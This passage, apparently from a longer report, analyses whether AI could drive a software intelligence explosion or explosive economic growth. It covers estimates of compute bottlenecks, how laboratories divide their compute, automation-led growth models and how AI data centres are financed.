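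Davidson's most persuasive point is that an AI company can learn a lot from training a tiny model, whereas a washing-machine company would learn little from building a tiny washing machine. With abundant labour, the AI company could also design each experiment more carefully, stop failing ones early and speed up the code at every level. Some ways of improving AI, such as building better tools around a finished model, may need few large experiments. A laboratory could concentrate on whichever method the chip shortage affected least.

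For these reasons Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. This is an informed guess based on his own thinking and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still maintain that the ceiling is low.

Even within Davidson's range, a serious bottleneck is possible. He says that the choice between σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 makes little difference early in an explosion, while research labour is 10 to 1,000 times what humans supply. He is right at the lower end, where ten times the labour raises output 2.8-fold at σ = 0.83 and 3.2-fold at σ = 1. But 1,000 times the labour raises output 10-fold and 32-fold respectively, and a million times the labour raises it 24-fold and 1,000-fold.

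Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Erdil and Barnett call a software explosion unlikely by default, and Davidson says it is hard to know whether he disagrees with their overall conclusion.

### What the laboratories' own purchases suggest

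Researchers can also estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Chips have become much cheaper relative to AI researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying far more compute per researcher, compute must be a good substitute for labour. If compute per researcher hardly changes, the company evidently needs the two in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied this reasoning to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They assembled 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024, combining headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of the compute that went into each company's models. They measured how much the ratio of compute to staff rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

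Their answer depends on what counts as an experiment. In the first version of their model, the second input alongside labour is computing power, and σ is estimated at 2.58. Labour then substitutes for compute so easily that a fixed supply of chips puts no ceiling on research. In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run, so each experiment needs more computation as the models grow. Here σ is estimated at −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run extra experiments.

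The same purchases support both results because they can be priced by the unit of computation or by the full-size experiment. A unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as they would if compute were replacing labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments even as these became more expensive relative to labour, they probably couldn't do without them.

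Whitfill and Wu also work out when software improvements would lead to explosive growth on fixed chips:

- If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, just as if research effort were the only input.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be greater than 1. With equal weights, this means r must be greater than 2.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

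The middle case explains why Eth and Davidson, who assumed σ = 1, still had to halve their estimate of r for fixed chips. Equal weights would imply a reduction of that size.

Neither estimate of σ is secure. The first drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although in their theory a σ below 1 means that a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on output. The ceiling might make little difference for a long time, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts it at roughly 300 times the starting output. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check.

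A more serious problem with the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on how much compute companies use for research. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same throughout their data, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

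### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

If small experiments remain informative as AI models grow, the first version of the model is closer to the truth, and chips may not be much of an obstacle. The second version is closer if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Tests on small models may reveal little about what works in frontier models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

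Davidson argues in the Forethought note that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models and twice as many automated researchers. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1, whatever σ is.

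This works only as long as researchers keep learning something new from experiments on models of that ability. The compute needed for each experiment must also fall about as fast as the compute needed to run an automated researcher, and there is no particular reason why it should. The advantage disappears if every useful experiment has to resemble the latest model, because better algorithms then make the experiments and the main training run more powerful by the same factor, and the laboratory can run no more full-size experiments than before.

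Davidson also argues from history. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic progress had depended on those experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence that laboratories can manage with fewer full-size tests, but weaker evidence that progress would continue with a fixed supply of chips, because the total compute available for smaller tests was rising quickly.

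The historical argument also assumes that the measured progress came from better algorithms. One study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to identify the inventions responsible, and found that much of the gain may have come from using a few of them on ever larger training runs.

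The researchers began with a small transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, including changes to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and to the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute required. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design called the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the gain was only 7.9-fold when the researchers tested all the improvements together.

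Next they trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold advantage.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other gain that depends on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. The two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally. For very small training runs, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement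 in chips over ten years.

If the supply of chips were fixed, a past invention whose advantage grows with compute would stop yielding extra efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by 63 percent a year. It doesn't improve relative to an ordinary transformer, because every model in the series has the same twofold advantage over it. Someone who took the 63 percent for the pace of invention would expect progress to continue after compute stopped growing.

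The finding weakens Davidson's historical argument, because efficiency could have risen steadily even if small experiments were producing few important discoveries. It also gives more reason to suspect that past estimates of r are too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Software could still improve, because training runs are already so big that a new design with the transformer's properties could bring a large gain on existing chips. But the laboratory would have to find that design, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that such inventions can look modest, or even harmful, in small tests.

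In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) and a team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. In their research, the algorithmic improvements that helped large models most also took the most compute to find and check. An automated laboratory short of chips would therefore have the most trouble finding these improvements.

Even so, Gundlach and colleagues' method offers Davidson some support. They measured how quickly each design improved as it grew, and could detect the transformer's growing advantage using models that are tiny by current standards. Automated researchers could screen thousands of new designs in the same way. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. They also had to extrapolate across several factors of ten in compute, so a small error in the measured trend would change the predicted gain considerably. Their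 study also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and anything invented after 2023, so its findings may not apply to much recent progress.

### How laboratories divide their compute

If companies already devote most of their research compute to experiments, automated researchers can gain a lot by choosing experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues, economists studying AI's effect on its own progress, collected the available figures in September 2026. They cite an estimate by Epoch that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models and 90 percent for experiments, defined broadly as training that did not directly shape the models it released. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and in the development of OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

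These figures conflict with the press report that Whitfill and Wu used. Epoch's estimate implies nine units of experimental compute for each unit of final training compute, while the press report implies a third of a unit. The two sources probably separate research from training differently. If the true ratio were nine to one in every year, Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ would not change, because only changes in the ratio affect them. If the ratio rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

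The large experimental share can support either side. Companies would be unlikely to spend nine tenths of this compute on experiments if researchers could easily replace them with thought. But a budget that large probably includes many failed runs, duplicated tests and experiments that a better researcher would have stopped early. No company has published enough detail to show how much of it is waste.

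Automated researchers also need chips to run on. The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers assumes that it uses all its chips for this, leaving none for experiments. If σ is 1 and the inputs have equal weight, the laboratory does best by using half its chips to run researchers and half for experiments, which would give it the equivalent of about 10 million researchers.

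OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Presumably the company expected more from extra AI labour than from other uses of those chips, which would be odd if a lack of experiments already held back all its research. But the share could still be small, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for research.

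### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

Better evidence will probably have to come from inside the companies. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

Whitfill is also one of Cunningham's co-authors, and their paper outlines such experiments. A laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Since this would be expensive, it could vary AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

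Changes this small could reveal an extreme bottleneck but not a moderate one. With equal weights, doubling research labour on fixed compute raises output by 38 percent if σ is 0.7, by 41 percent if it is 1, and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. A manager could not tell these gains apart. If σ were close to zero, the gain would almost vanish, and even a survey might detect that. With 100 times the labour, output would rise about 4-fold, 10-fold and 35-fold for the same three values of σ. A company could not hire that many people for a trial, but it could give some teams 100 times as much AI labour as others while holding their experimental compute equal.

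## How could automating ordinary work drive acceleration?

A company that runs short of chips can buy more, and on the broad-automation view, AI's earnings would pay for them. But investment can't increase the supply of people in the same way. A bakery that reinvests its profits can double its ovens within a year, but the supply of bakers depends on births, schooling and migration, so the extra ovens eventually stand idle. If AI and robots could do the bakers' work, the bakery could buy them along with the ovens. Revenue from the added output would then pay for more AI and robots, which would produce still more output.

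Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $40,000 and earns $40,000 a year after electricity and wear. If the owner reinvests half of that income, each AI worker pays for half of another one every year, so the workforce grows by 50 percent annually. A thousand AI workers become 1,500 after one year and about 58,000 after ten. These figures are invented to show that the growth rate depends on the ratio of earnings to hardware cost. If the hardware cost $80,000, growth would fall to 25 percent a year.

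Growth of 50 percent would not last if nothing else expanded, because workers need machines, buildings and materials. Economists often approximate output with the formula

Y = A L^0.6 K^0.4

where L is labour, K is capital and A is productivity. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of income. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Output per worker falls by 24 percent, so an AI worker that used to earn $40,000 now earns about $30,000, and the growth of the workforce slows to 38 percent a year. Doubling labour and capital together multiplies output by 2^0.6 × 2^0.4 = 2, and each worker earns as much as before.

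An economy that can invest in both labour and capital could therefore keep growing fast without new technology. For growth to accelerate, productivity has to rise too, so that doubling them more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

### Why growth might accelerate

Erdil and Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, made the case for increasing returns while they worked at Epoch AI. Their 2023 paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examines whether AI could bring "explosive growth", meaning a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by at least 30 percent, about ten times the growth rate of today's rich economies.

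Their first argument treats AI workers as a kind of capital, because investment can produce them. In the equations

Y = A K^b

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) I^λ

K stands for all the machines and AI workers together, and I is spending on research. The exponent b shows how output responds when K grows. As in the earlier equation for software, λ measures the benefit of extra research effort and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

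λ/φ + b > 1.

The ratio λ/φ is the whole economy's version of r, the returns to research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use about 0.32 for the United States, taken from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. If copying every factory and worker doubles output, b is 1 and b + λ/φ is 1.32. Growth still accelerates if b is as low as 0.69.

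A software explosion on fixed chips needs r above 1, so a value of 0.32 would rule it out. The economic loop can still accelerate at that value because most of the extra output comes from copying workers and machines, and technology only has to supply the rest. But building those copies takes longer than changing software.

Erdil and Besiroglu find some support for their equations in history. For most of the past, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth sped up. Around 1900, richer societies began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra workers, and growth stopped accelerating. With AI workers, extra output would again produce extra workers. Erdil and Besiroglu call this moderately strong evidence, since historians' figures for the distant past are unreliable and some economists think institutions matter more than the number of workers.

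Their second argument leaves out new technology altogether. If the economy saves a share s of its output, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year when the hardware for one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7).

They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and that hardware this fast would cost about $15,000 at the prices they use. A savings rate of 20 percent is then enough, which is similar to past rates in Western countries. If the hardware cost $40,000, as in the invented example, the required rate would be about 40 percent. Building delays of a few years lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

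The $15,000 figure assumes AI software as efficient as the brain, and it covers compute and electricity but not robot bodies. It therefore suits office work much better than construction or nursing. Since the result depends on the average cost across the whole economy, expensive robots could raise the required savings rate well above 20 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a one-off surge. If AI took over many jobs within a few years, output could jump during those years even if growth later returned to normal.

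### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine counterarguments, and none convinces them that explosive growth is impossible. They take regulation seriously, because governments could restrict the training or use of AI. But to hold growth down for long, governments would have to coordinate worldwide and control many companies and individuals, all with strong reasons to defect. The rules would also become harder to enforce as training kept getting cheaper.

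Other objections are that growth could be slowed by things investment cannot quickly supply, such as land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this, but they complain that critics rarely calculate when the limits would bind. A limit that stops the economy after it has grown a hundredfold would not prevent explosive growth before then. They are also unconvinced by the objection that people will insist on goods made by other people, which they think often underrates how flexible such AI would be.

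They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence in this estimate because it applies economic models far outside the conditions they were tested in. They also cite Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate of 30 percent, which is conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving.

So the founders' argument for the economic loop is much less certain than their company's plan to automate the whole economy might suggest. It also starts from AI that can already replace workers in most or all jobs, without explaining how AI gets that far.

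### Connecting chips, automation and investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, tries to fill this gap. It is an integrated assessment model, a type of simulation that climate researchers use to study the economy and the climate together. GATE replaces the climate with AI development and has three parts:

- A model of AI development in which progress depends on compute and better algorithms.
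- An automation model that links this progress to the work AI can do.
- A growth model in which output depends on labour, capital and ideas, and ideas get harder to find.

Together the three parts make up the economic loop, with better algorithms helping at one point in it.

Investment in GATE is endogenous, meaning that the simulation calculates how much to invest instead of using a spending path set by the user. If AI becomes more profitable, it can attract more investment and so develop faster. GATE also includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. For example, a country that tried to build ten years' worth of data centres in one year would bid up the price of electrical transformers and the wages of electricians.

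Epoch AI has put GATE online, where users can enter their own assumptions and try out policies. This makes it better suited to comparing scenarios than to predicting which one will happen. The link between compute and automation is especially uncertain because nobody has yet trained an AI system that can do every job, so nobody knows how much compute that would take. Users who enter different estimates of that amount can get very different results.

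### How much growth comes from research?

In an Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett use past growth to argue that ordinary work matters more than research. They note that US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of this growth came from capital deepening, as workers got more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after economists account for extra labour and capital.

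Government statisticians attribute only 0.2 percentage points of annual labour productivity growth to research paid for by private firms. Public research makes up about a quarter of research spending, and Fieldhouse and Mertens, whom Erdil and Barnett cite, attribute a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it, or another 0.2 points. The two estimates add up to 0.4 points, about a fifth of labour productivity growth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, experience on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

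The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that capital deepening contributes about five times as much to growth as private research does, and that a one percent increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a one percent increase in research. They conclude that AI would add most by doing ordinary work.

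One reply is that the figures undercount spillovers, the benefits that a discovery brings to people other than its inventor. Erdil and Barnett answer that research can't explain most of the differences in productivity between countries and periods, because too many other things affect productivity. They add that even if research explained all of these differences, a one percent rise in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3 percent, half as much as a one percent rise in labour would.

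That answer doesn't deal with capital deepening, the growth in capital per worker. Firms buy new machines partly because research has made them worth buying. Without new technology, firms would soon run out of profitable uses for more of the old machines. In standard growth theory, most long-run growth in capital per worker follows from rising productivity. Counting the investment that research makes worthwhile as part of its contribution raises research's share of labour productivity growth from about a fifth to about a half.

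Erdil and Barnett's lower estimate also weakens the earlier case for increasing returns. The 0.32 figure comes from work that attributes all productivity growth to research, an assumption that Erdil and Barnett call unsupported. If research explains only half, the figure falls to about 0.16, and b has to exceed 0.84 for returns to increase. Growth could still accelerate, especially if experience on the job also improves productivity as output expands, but scarce land or energy could more easily prevent it.

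Past shares may also be a poor guide to where AI would add most. The country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the same number of AI workers would be about a 20 times larger percentage increase in the research workforce. If a 1% increase in research labour raises output a fifth as much as a 1% increase in labour in general, an AI worker adds four times as much to output in research as elsewhere. This calculation is rough because some of the measured effect of research comes from equipment and the benefits can take years to arrive.

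The advantage of using AI workers in research would also shrink as more of them moved into it. With the same figures, it would disappear once research had about four times its present labour, equivalent to about a fifth of today's whole workforce. Any further AI workers would then add more value in ordinary jobs than in research. The first AI workers might therefore be worth most in research even if Erdil and Barnett are right that most of the eventual value comes from elsewhere. Firms might still put them into ordinary jobs first, since a company captures only part of the benefit of its research.

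None of these figures measures the returns to AI research in particular. The central estimate of r for computer vision is 1.4, more than four times the figure for the whole economy, so an average across all industries could hide one field in which progress is self-reinforcing.

Economic value also doesn't measure strategic importance. A laboratory that gained a year's lead in AI might add almost nothing to national output that year and still acquire dangerous abilities before anyone else. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of AI that is superhuman at software engineering but little else. It might do little for growth, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

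### What if people still have to do some of the work?

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that few critics quantified their objections. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do so for the tasks that AI has not yet taken over, which they call weak links because production depends on completing every step. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts worked.

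Suppose AI does some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost, while everything else stays the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of national output, then

output afterwards ÷ output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows the gain in output for software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, and for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third.

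| σ | Unlimited free software | Unlimited free cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ for single tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond by changing which tasks machines do. As further evidence, they cite the fall in computers' share of national income from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, despite enormous growth in computing power. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

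Jones has since used a larger share for cognitive labour, half of all inputs, and calculated that replacing all of it would raise output by 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports the calculation. The formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2.

### How slowly would growth accelerate?

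These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. They base the simulation on US history since 1950. Machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and about 81 percent by 2023. On the tasks they had taken over, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did on the remaining ones.

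One version of the simulation assumes that AI continues this pattern. In the March 2026 draft, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy could reach infinite income, so the equations stop making sense at that point.

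The figures have changed with each revision. In the January draft, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent. In slides for a talk on 1 May, Jones gave growth of up to 13 percent in the fast version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, gives 2040 as the date for that figure and reports that the later version of the paper uses σ = 0.2.

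The historical estimates behind the simulation are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each period. In their January draft, they warned that better estimates could change the results. When they halve the estimated rate of automation, machines' advantage over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

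Even the slow version is close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of its feedback in one number, Φ, and growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. They approximate it as

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) ÷ 3%

where x is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With x = 1.7 percent and σ = 0.3, Φ comes out just below 1. It passes 1 at about x = 1.75 percent, a difference far too small for ChatGPT's estimates to detect. The simulation is therefore much better evidence that growth would speed up slowly than that it would never explode. In the slow version, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people keep 3 percent of tasks for ever or machines eventually do them all.

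Bayesian Investor accepts the formula but expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, based on a forecast that robots will match people at general labour by about 2030. Once people no longer do any essential tasks, their slow improvement no longer limits growth, whatever σ is. Jones and Tonetti's equations imply the same, so the disagreement is about when machines will take over the last tasks. The 2030 date is one blogger's forecast, which extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. But Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to weak links.

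### Weak links in both loops

Tasks that people still do can slow either feedback loop, including the one in AI research, as in Tadepalli's model. But a laboratory has fewer kinds of task than a whole economy, and almost none are physical. If AI can do all of a laboratory's tasks, human labour no longer limits its research, though experimental compute may.

Jones and Tonetti's simulation cannot show AI research being automated well before other work, because research in it uses the same mix of goods as everything else and a single process automates both. Models with separate industries, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), allow software research to be automated first.

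The speed of the economic loop depends on which tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still comfort patients with dementia, run kindergartens, rewire old buildings and negotiate business deals. Slow progress in kindergartens would hold down total output, but chip factories depend on electricians and contract negotiators, not on automated kindergartens. If AI and robots could do all the work of making chips, generating power and building data centres, the loop could run quickly even while national growth stayed modest.

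Even if people did all the building, the loop could continue for some years. AI is still a small part of the economy, so its revenue could multiply several times before overall economic growth rose much above 2 percent.

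## Can revenue and investment keep compute growing?

AI companies can't pay for new data centres out of this year's sales, because a data centre earns nothing until it is finished. Investors and lenders cover the difference. When customers spend more on a company's models, investors advance it much larger sums against future sales. The company spends this money on chips, buildings and power, trains a better model and has more to sell. Spending can far exceed revenue for a time, but only while investors expect revenue to catch up.

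Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's computing power is financed. In November 2025, when Anthropic's customers were paying it less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chips will draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most lenders with this protection earn 5.75 percent interest. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they earn 8.5 percent. Five building projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion, with Google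 backing part of the rent.

If the lease payments have to repay the whole debt over five years at about 6 percent interest, Anthropic will owe roughly $8 billion a year for the chips alone. That would have taken nearly all its revenue when it announced the plan, but would take about 12 percent at its sales in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit the leading laboratories in the near term. However, the guarantees link the companies' finances, so if demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom and Google would have to pay just when their own sales of chips and computing were falling.

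### What customers pay

The latest revenue figures cover July to September 2026. Anthropic published its figures before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI's figures come from unnamed people familiar with a 10 November presentation to investors, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

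| | Revenue in the quarter | Growth from the previous quarter | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $17 billion | About 47% | $567 million |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | Nearly 50% | $10.9 billion |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so adding their figures gives only a rough total. It comes to $27 billion for the quarter, or $108 billion at an annual rate.

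*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios article that also relied on unnamed sources, gave a higher figure for OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, nearly $70 billion. Ten billion dollars in a quarter is only $40 billion a year. To reach a $70 billion rate by the end of September with that quarterly total, OpenAI would have needed to earn almost $6 billion in September and only about $2 billion in each of July and August. The Axios figure may have included signed contracts that had not yet produced revenue, or it may have been wrong.

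OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its operating costs of about $21 billion, and the company needed money from elsewhere for the rest. Anthropic's customers covered almost all of its operating costs, but other companies borrowed the money to build much of its future computing capacity.

Higher sales also bring higher costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that a laboratory needs more compute for each new customer, and often has to buy it before knowing how many customers there will be. In April, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because it had bought too little. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* noted in early 2025 that the compute for training and experiments has to come out of the margin left after serving customers. It guessed that customers would use about 60 percent of a laboratory's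 compute, training 30 percent and experiments 10 percent. Revenue growth therefore speeds up research only if it exceeds the cost of serving the extra customers, or if investors make up the difference.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

A few very large companies account for most of the spending on data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to company reports compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84 percent more than a year earlier and almost eight times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The four companies expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in all of 2026.

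These companies earn revenue from AI, including what laboratories pay them for computing. But their older businesses supply much of the money for AI, and some of those businesses are slowing. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that Google's sales of search and other advertising grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and that sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2 percent. Some AI products are taking customers from the older businesses that fund them.

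Investment has also outgrown the cash these companies generate. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* reports Epoch AI's estimate that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23 percent. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The four companies' combined spending did exceed their cash flow that quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times figures, reports a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion for Amazon, Google and Meta, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. A year earlier, the first three had a surplus of $36.4 billion.

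They are making up the shortfall by borrowing and selling shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Investors were less enthusiastic after the October results, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost nearly $500 billion in market value in a day. The companies have still told investors they will spend more in 2027, and Google alone has promised future purchases of $924 billion. Commitments of this size would sustain spending for a while even if AI revenue disappointed.

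Whether finance is already a constraint depends on the borrower. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck in an article introducing a discussion with executives of three specialist cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies are much smaller than Google or Amazon, so a lender has less to rely on if AI revenue falls short. Epoch AI's more optimistic conclusion is based on a laboratory with fast-growing sales and the backing of two rich suppliers.

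Those sales still have to cover large equipment costs. Google says about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If the same share applies to all four companies, the equipment they buy in 2026 has to bring in about $79 billion a year to recover its price, before electricity and staff. The equipment they buy in 2027 will have to bring in at least as much again.

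### How fast compute is growing

The amount of new computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI chips has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The two figures are compatible because the total takes time to reflect a slowdown in new sales.

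The largest training runs have grown faster still. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. Training can outpace the supply of chips only if the biggest runs take a growing share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share could rise at most three- to fivefold. If training kept growing fivefold a year and the supply of chips grew between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold, they would reach that limit in roughly two to four years. Laboratories could delay this a little by training for longer or by giving final training runs a larger part of their compute.

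After that, the supply of chips would have to grow faster, or training would have to slow down. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes, because spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

A forecast that assumes slower growth in training compute should also assume slower progress in software, because inventions such as the transformer bring their largest gains in big training runs. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, name slower compute growth as one reason AI progress might slow down, and Whitfill has co-written a separate paper on the subject.

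### How many more years can spending grow like this?

A simple calculation gives an idea of when spending has to slow down. The four companies expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026, taking the middle of their range. Wage and output figures in Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, imply world output of about $107 trillion a year. Five percent of that is $5.35 trillion, and 10 percent is $10.7 trillion. If spending grows at a constant annual rate g, the time it takes to reach a target is

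years = ln(target ÷ $730 billion) ÷ ln(1 + g).

| Growth in spending per year | Years from 2026 to 5% of world output | Years from 2026 to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, the rise over the past year | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 70%, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 37%, if spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

The last row uses Fitzgerald's forecast for 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24, which would be growth of about 59 percent if the estimate covers the same companies.

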